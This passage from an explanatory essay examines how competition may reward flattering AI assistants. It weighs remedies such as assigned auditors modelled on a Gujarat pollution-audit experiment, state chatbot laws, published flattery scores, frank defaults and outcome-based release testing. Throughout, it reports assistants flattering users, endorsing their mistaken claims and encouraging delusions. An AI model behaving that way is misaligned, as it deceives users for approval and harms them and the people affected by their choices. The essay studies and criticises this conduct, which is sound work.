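There is some direct evidence that developers offer less flattery than users want. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update even though users had preferred that version in testing. But the company acted after a public outcry over extreme flattery, so the episode shows that there is a limit to flattery but doesn't show that assistants usually flatter less than users want.

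The high rate of flattery in Claude's conversations about relationships and spirituality also doesn't settle whether competition has made assistants more flattering. It fits the idea that assistants agree more where people most want agreement. But these subjects also offer few facts to check, so a model could flatter more there whatever users preferred.

The explanation for the flat trend may vary by use. People who want working code may hardly notice flattery, and people with a money problem may already get as much encouragement as they like. In personal conversations, developers may be holding back flattery that would win users. The flat trend comes from 60 messages about standard problems from economics research, such as how to split a budget, so it is a poor guide to how assistants have changed in personal conversations.

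## What could stop competition for users from rewarding flattery?

A training reform changes how a company rewards its models, but users still choose between assistants and managers still choose which version to release. Other remedies act on those choices. Someone other than the user could pick the assistant, the law could limit flattery for every company, or companies could judge a new version by something other than how much people like it. Regulators and universities have tried some of these ideas with auditors and teachers, whose clients and students also prefer lenient assessments.

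### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The Senate's plan to assign credit raters, which was not adopted, would have stopped bond issuers from choosing their own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers took a similar choice away from factories that had been hiring their own pollution auditors.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

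Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
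3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

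The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show that assignment would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some re-checking. Without re-checking, a plant could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. The experiment also ended after two years, and auditors and plants might find ways around a permanent system.

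### Who could choose for users?

Employers, schools and health systems could fill the regulator's role for AI, because they buy software that other people use. A pupil who dislikes a frank answer can't switch the school's account to a more agreeable assistant, so users' preferences no longer decide which assistant they get.

But the preferences could easily return if the school chose its supplier by how satisfied pupils were or how often they logged in. The school would also need something like Gujarat's re-checks. It could test a sample of the assistant's answers to pupils' faulty proofs and tie part of the supplier's fee to how often the assistant caught the mistake. For questions with no right answer, it could use Conlon and Schwardmann's method by sending the same question from users who lean opposite ways and checking whether the advice changes sides.

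Institutional buyers have limited influence, because people can also choose their own assistants on their phones. Users seem to like flattery most in conversations about their own lives, and few people would want their employer to choose the assistant that advises them about their marriage. An employer might also welcome an assistant that talks staff out of complaining, since that would serve its own interests. Institutional choice may work best when a health service offers an assistant for counselling, since the conversations are personal and the service has professional duties towards its patients.

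### Laws that name flattery

A legal limit on flattery targets the third link, because a developer that learns flattery wins users can't lawfully act on that. It also protects companies that would prefer to be frank, since their rivals must follow the same rule.

US state officials first tried to use existing laws. On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. They warned of a rise in "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and threatened civil and criminal action if the companies didn't create adequate safeguards, Inside Investigator reported. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) says the attorneys general regard these outputs as "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users, and cited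 existing duties to warn of risks and to avoid marketing defective products.

The letter created no new rules. Fox Rothschild's explanation of it also ties sycophancy to a model that pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting the people who evaluate its answers. That description fits preference-based training better than it fits a model that was trained on rewards that don't depend on users and flatters because its developer picked the version that kept the most users.

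State legislatures have since gone further, with nearly 100 chatbot bills appearing in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By 1 September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, three of which were already in force. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) found that all twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Most also require reasonable measures against manipulating minors into longer use.

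Three states have gone on to restrict praise or flattery by name, but only towards users under 18.

| State | What the chatbot may not do | Who can enforce it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Use "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents | 1 July 2027 |
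| Washington | Give "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | The state and individuals, under consumer protection law | 1 January 2027 |

The Washington wording comes from the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The law firm Hunton lists excessive praise among the techniques that the enacted law restricts.

The differences in wording matter for market-level selection. Washington's phrase depends on what the praise is designed to do, so a company that picked the winner of an A/B test without knowing why people came back could argue that it never designed the praise to prolong use. New York's rule depends only on the output, whatever the company's reasons. California's is closest to the usual meaning of sycophancy, because it depends on how the praise compares with what the situation deserves.

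New York's rule broadened as the bill progressed. The New York State Senate's January draft, *S. 9051* (2026), covered only answers that put flattery above the user's safety. The Senate's final text, *S. 9051--B* (2026), removed that condition and doesn't define flattery. It covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion chatbots, with exceptions for narrow business uses. It also stops a chatbot from using personal information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This could reduce flattery by itself, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stored profile made models more agreeable.

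These rules are hard to apply. Popular AI's commentary *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (2026) finds no direct answer in the law's text on whether "That's a smart question" would be illegal. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The Business Council, a business lobby, objected in its statement against the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that it would cover educational tools that help minors. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* calls "excessive praise" a subjective standard.

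A vague rule with large penalties could also make assistants too harsh. A chatbot company that can be fined for flattering a teenager, but not for discouraging one, has a reason to withhold deserved praise. Credit rating agencies similarly became too pessimistic after the Dodd-Frank Act. The law allows New York's attorney general to issue regulations that define flattery, which could reduce this risk.

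Grading offers some evidence on what a common limit does. Conversable Economist (2014) describes a policy that set a standard of 3.3, about a B+, for average grades. The gap between lenient and strict departments narrowed. Students became less likely to take courses in the departments that had been lenient, and they gave the teachers there worse evaluations. The limit removed part of what had attracted students, but they still didn't like strict grading. If AI works the same way, the companies whose models flatter most would lose the most from a limit and have the most reason to oppose it.

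On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government agencies published national rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported that the rules came into force on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services. Emotional dependence overlaps with flattery, but a chatbot could make someone dependent without ever agreeing with their mistakes.

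### Who audits the chatbots?

California's law, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, also requires independent child-safety audits. Chatbots already on the market must have a first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years, according to the bill's text (CalMatters, 2026). OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

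The company hires and pays its own auditor. It can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor certifies the findings under penalty of perjury.

This has the same weakness as Cuomo's 2008 settlement with the rating agencies, because the client still chooses who evaluates it. It also resembles Gujarat's old system, whose safeguards didn't prevent widespread false reports. A chatbot company that dislikes one audit can hire a different firm two years later, and auditors who want repeat business will know that.

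The threat of a perjury charge is serious, and an auditor examining written policies can less easily invent results than one reporting pollution readings that nobody checks. But the attorney general receives only a company-written summary of each audit and needs a reason to request the full report. Gujarat's experiment suggests that the state could also assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that the companies finance, and have someone else repeat a random sample of the tests.

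### Agreements between companies

Companies could also agree with each other to limit flattery. That would be quicker than passing laws in fifty states and could cover adults. But competitors who agree on what to sell may break antitrust law.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

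The lawsuit is about the pace of development, and its allegations are unproven. A pact on flattery might be easier to challenge, because the companies would be agreeing to withhold something that some customers are known to like. The companies could argue that flattery makes the product worse and that users mistake it for quality, but they would have to persuade a court. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

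It might be safer for companies to agree only on how to measure flattery and to decide separately how to respond to their own scores. Whether that would help depends on who reads the scores.

### How publishing scores can backfire

In April 1996, Cornell University's Faculty Senate tried to discourage lenient grading by voting to publish each course's median grade online and print it on students' transcripts (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman 2009, *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*). An employer could then see that a B- in a course with a median of C+ might be better than a B+ in a course with a median of A. The Senate hoped that students would become more willing to take strictly graded courses.

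The medians went online in 1997, but technical problems kept them off the transcripts. Students could therefore find the lenient courses, while employers still couldn't tell which grades were inflated. Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, examined more than 800,000 course enrolment records from 1990 to 2004. Before the medians went online, a course's previous median grade had no relationship with its enrolment. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with 18% higher enrolment. The website averaged 103 visits a day when students were choosing next semester's courses and 48 a day outside the registration periods.

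The strongest students were less drawn to lenient courses. Courses whose previous median was one grade higher had a share of students with high admission-test scores about 4.5 percentage points lower, against an average of 35%.

Bar and Zussman's model shows how students' course choices can raise average grades even if no teacher changes their standards. In their example, students choose between a lenient course and a strict one. When students know nothing about grading, half take each course and the average grade is 0.75 out of 1. When all students know how the courses are graded, about 65% take the lenient one and the average rises to 0.79. This is the same process as users moving towards the more agreeable of several honestly trained models.

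The real data are less clear. A high median can also reflect good teaching, as Bar and Zussman acknowledge. The effect became small and insignificant when they added courses offered every semester and those with fewer than ten students. Average grades at Cornell's College of Arts and Sciences rose from 3.10 to about 3.30 over the period, but part of that rise came before the medians went online.

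Cornell planned to print median grades on transcripts only for students entering in 2008 (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2007), and the Faculty Senate abandoned the experiment in May 2009 (Econlife, 2017). The part of the policy that might have rewarded strict courses was therefore barely tried.

Publishing scores can also affect the people who award the grades. *Information and Inflation* is a study of Occidental College in California, which began showing its instructors the average grades across campus. Grades then rose by 0.08 points more in courses that had been below the average than in courses that had been above it. Some instructors may have felt they were being unfair to their students. A developer that learns its assistant is franker than its rivals' might similarly decide the assistant is too harsh.

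However, a flattery score would be less useful to someone seeking leniency than a median grade was. Cornell's students could show their high grades to employers, but a user gains nothing outside the conversation from being told they were right. People also say they want AI to be truthful, so if a published score showed that an assistant endorses 38% of users' mistaken claims, many would probably take it as a warning.

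Disclosing flattery scores is more likely to work when the readers want accuracy and can act on the scores, as employers can with a transcript. Such readers include companies, schools and health services choosing an assistant, as well as journalists and regulators. All AI companies would need to take the same test, run by someone they don't choose. Otherwise each could take several tests and publish only the best result, which is another form of rating shopping. The test should also cover the product as people use it, with its system prompt and memory on, since both can change how much a model agrees with users.

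### Frank by default, agreeable on request

A company could make its assistant frank by default and let users ask for more agreement. Someone who wants a sympathetic listener could then change a setting instead of switching to a competitor. This weakens the second link, because the company loses fewer users by making its assistant frank by default.

In the earlier example of user choice, an honestly trained model endorsed 30% of wrong claims, but users preferred a model that endorsed 50%. If one user in five switched to a 50% setting, the average across all users would be 34%, compared with 50% if the company made that setting the default for everyone.

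This calculation depends heavily on how many people would change the setting. If the share who switched matched the share who preferred the flattering assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the average would be about 41%. But that experiment asked everyone to choose, whereas a default stays in place unless people make the effort to change it. People also tend to rate franker assistants lower, so the first company to make one its default could lose some users who never look at the settings.

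The label on the setting would matter too. "Supportive" sounds harmless, whereas "Takes your side, even when you may be wrong" would let people know what they were choosing.

Companies might also keep an assistant's warmth but remove its agreement. If people like flattery mainly because it makes them feel understood, an assistant might give them that feeling without endorsing what they did. Training for warmth can make models less accurate, so developers would have to check both warmth and accuracy. No one has tested whether users would choose a warm, frank assistant over a warm, flattering one.

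### Judging a release by what happens later

Before releasing a new version, a company could ask people how their decisions turned out. This would break the third link, because the company would no longer reward versions for being liked immediately. Gujarat's second-year scheme also tied pay to a later check. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that this improved reporting beyond what the other changes achieved, though that evidence doesn't come from the random assignment.

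For coding, a company could count how many of the assistant's changes developers had to undo within a month. For personal advice, it could ask users a few weeks later whether they regretted what they did.

People rarely know what would have happened with different advice. Someone who ended a friendship with a flattering assistant's encouragement may feel sure that it was the right decision. Individual users can't make this comparison alone, but a company can run an A/B test that randomly assigns people to different versions of the assistant. A version whose users more often lose friends or regret their decisions has done worse, even if none of them blames the assistant.

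Reported regret could still be biased, because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. Asking what happened would be better than asking how people feel. Some people won't answer, and others won't want a company asking about their marriage. Waiting a month also delays a release, a disadvantage when rivals release every few weeks. Companies might accept the delay only for large changes to tone or memory.

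Simply measuring satisfaction for longer probably won't do the same job, since people may not tire of flattery.

### Making flattery expensive

Lawsuits also act on the third link by adding a cost to flattery that might otherwise be profitable, as the threat of lawsuits did with generous credit ratings. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) that Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The company announced its bankruptcy that month, but the timing doesn't show that the lawsuits caused it. ABC News reported that eight states also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

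But most of the harm from flattery is too small or too hard to trace for anyone to sue over. Someone who falls out with their sister after one-sided advice may never suspect the assistant. Even in severe cases, a family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. New York's January draft would have let injured people sue, and would have presumed that a chatbot contributed if it encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves. The final law dropped both provisions and left enforcement to the attorney general. California's law does let children and their parents sue over actual harm. According to the California State Senate, a company can be liable if it doesn't take reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs, including excessive praise or flattery.

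Severe cases could still lead a company to reduce flattery for everyone. If it makes its main model less likely to encourage delusions, the model will probably also become somewhat less likely to endorse a bad business plan. But the company could instead detect only the most dangerous conversations and handle those differently, which would reduce its legal risk without reducing ordinary flattery.

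### Adults who want a supportive assistant

One objection to all these remedies is that adults should be able to use the assistant they like, as many of GPT-4o's defenders argued when OpenAI removed the model. Adults are free to read newspapers that share their politics and choose friends who take their side. A state would need a good reason to forbid chatbots that do the same.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as flattery. If a regulator relied on the votes of Reddit readers, as Cheng and colleagues did, an assistant could break the rules by telling someone from another culture that they were right to put their parents' wishes first. Conlon and Schwardmann's method avoids part of this problem because nobody has to judge who is right, but it wouldn't detect empty praise or an assistant that gives the same bad advice to everyone.

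Much of what people want from a supportive assistant isn't flattery. Encouraging someone who is doing well, or listening without offering a verdict, doesn't go beyond the evidence. People's choices are a good reason not to interfere only if they know what they are choosing. Cheng and colleagues' participants mostly seem not to have noticed the flattery, so their preference for it wasn't a considered decision. A frank default with a clearly labelled alternative respects the people who do make a considered decision.

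The new state laws are meant to protect minors, but they affect adults too. In New York, companies may offer the restricted features only to users whose age they have checked by an approved method. Until the state issues detailed regulations, companies must offer at least one method that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to them. California lets companies skip the age check if they give every user most of the protections meant for children. Companies may find it simpler to make one cautious assistant for everybody.

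Even a fully informed adult's choice of assistant affects other people. If flattery makes someone less willing to apologise, it also harms the friend or sister they quarrelled with, who had no say in the choice.
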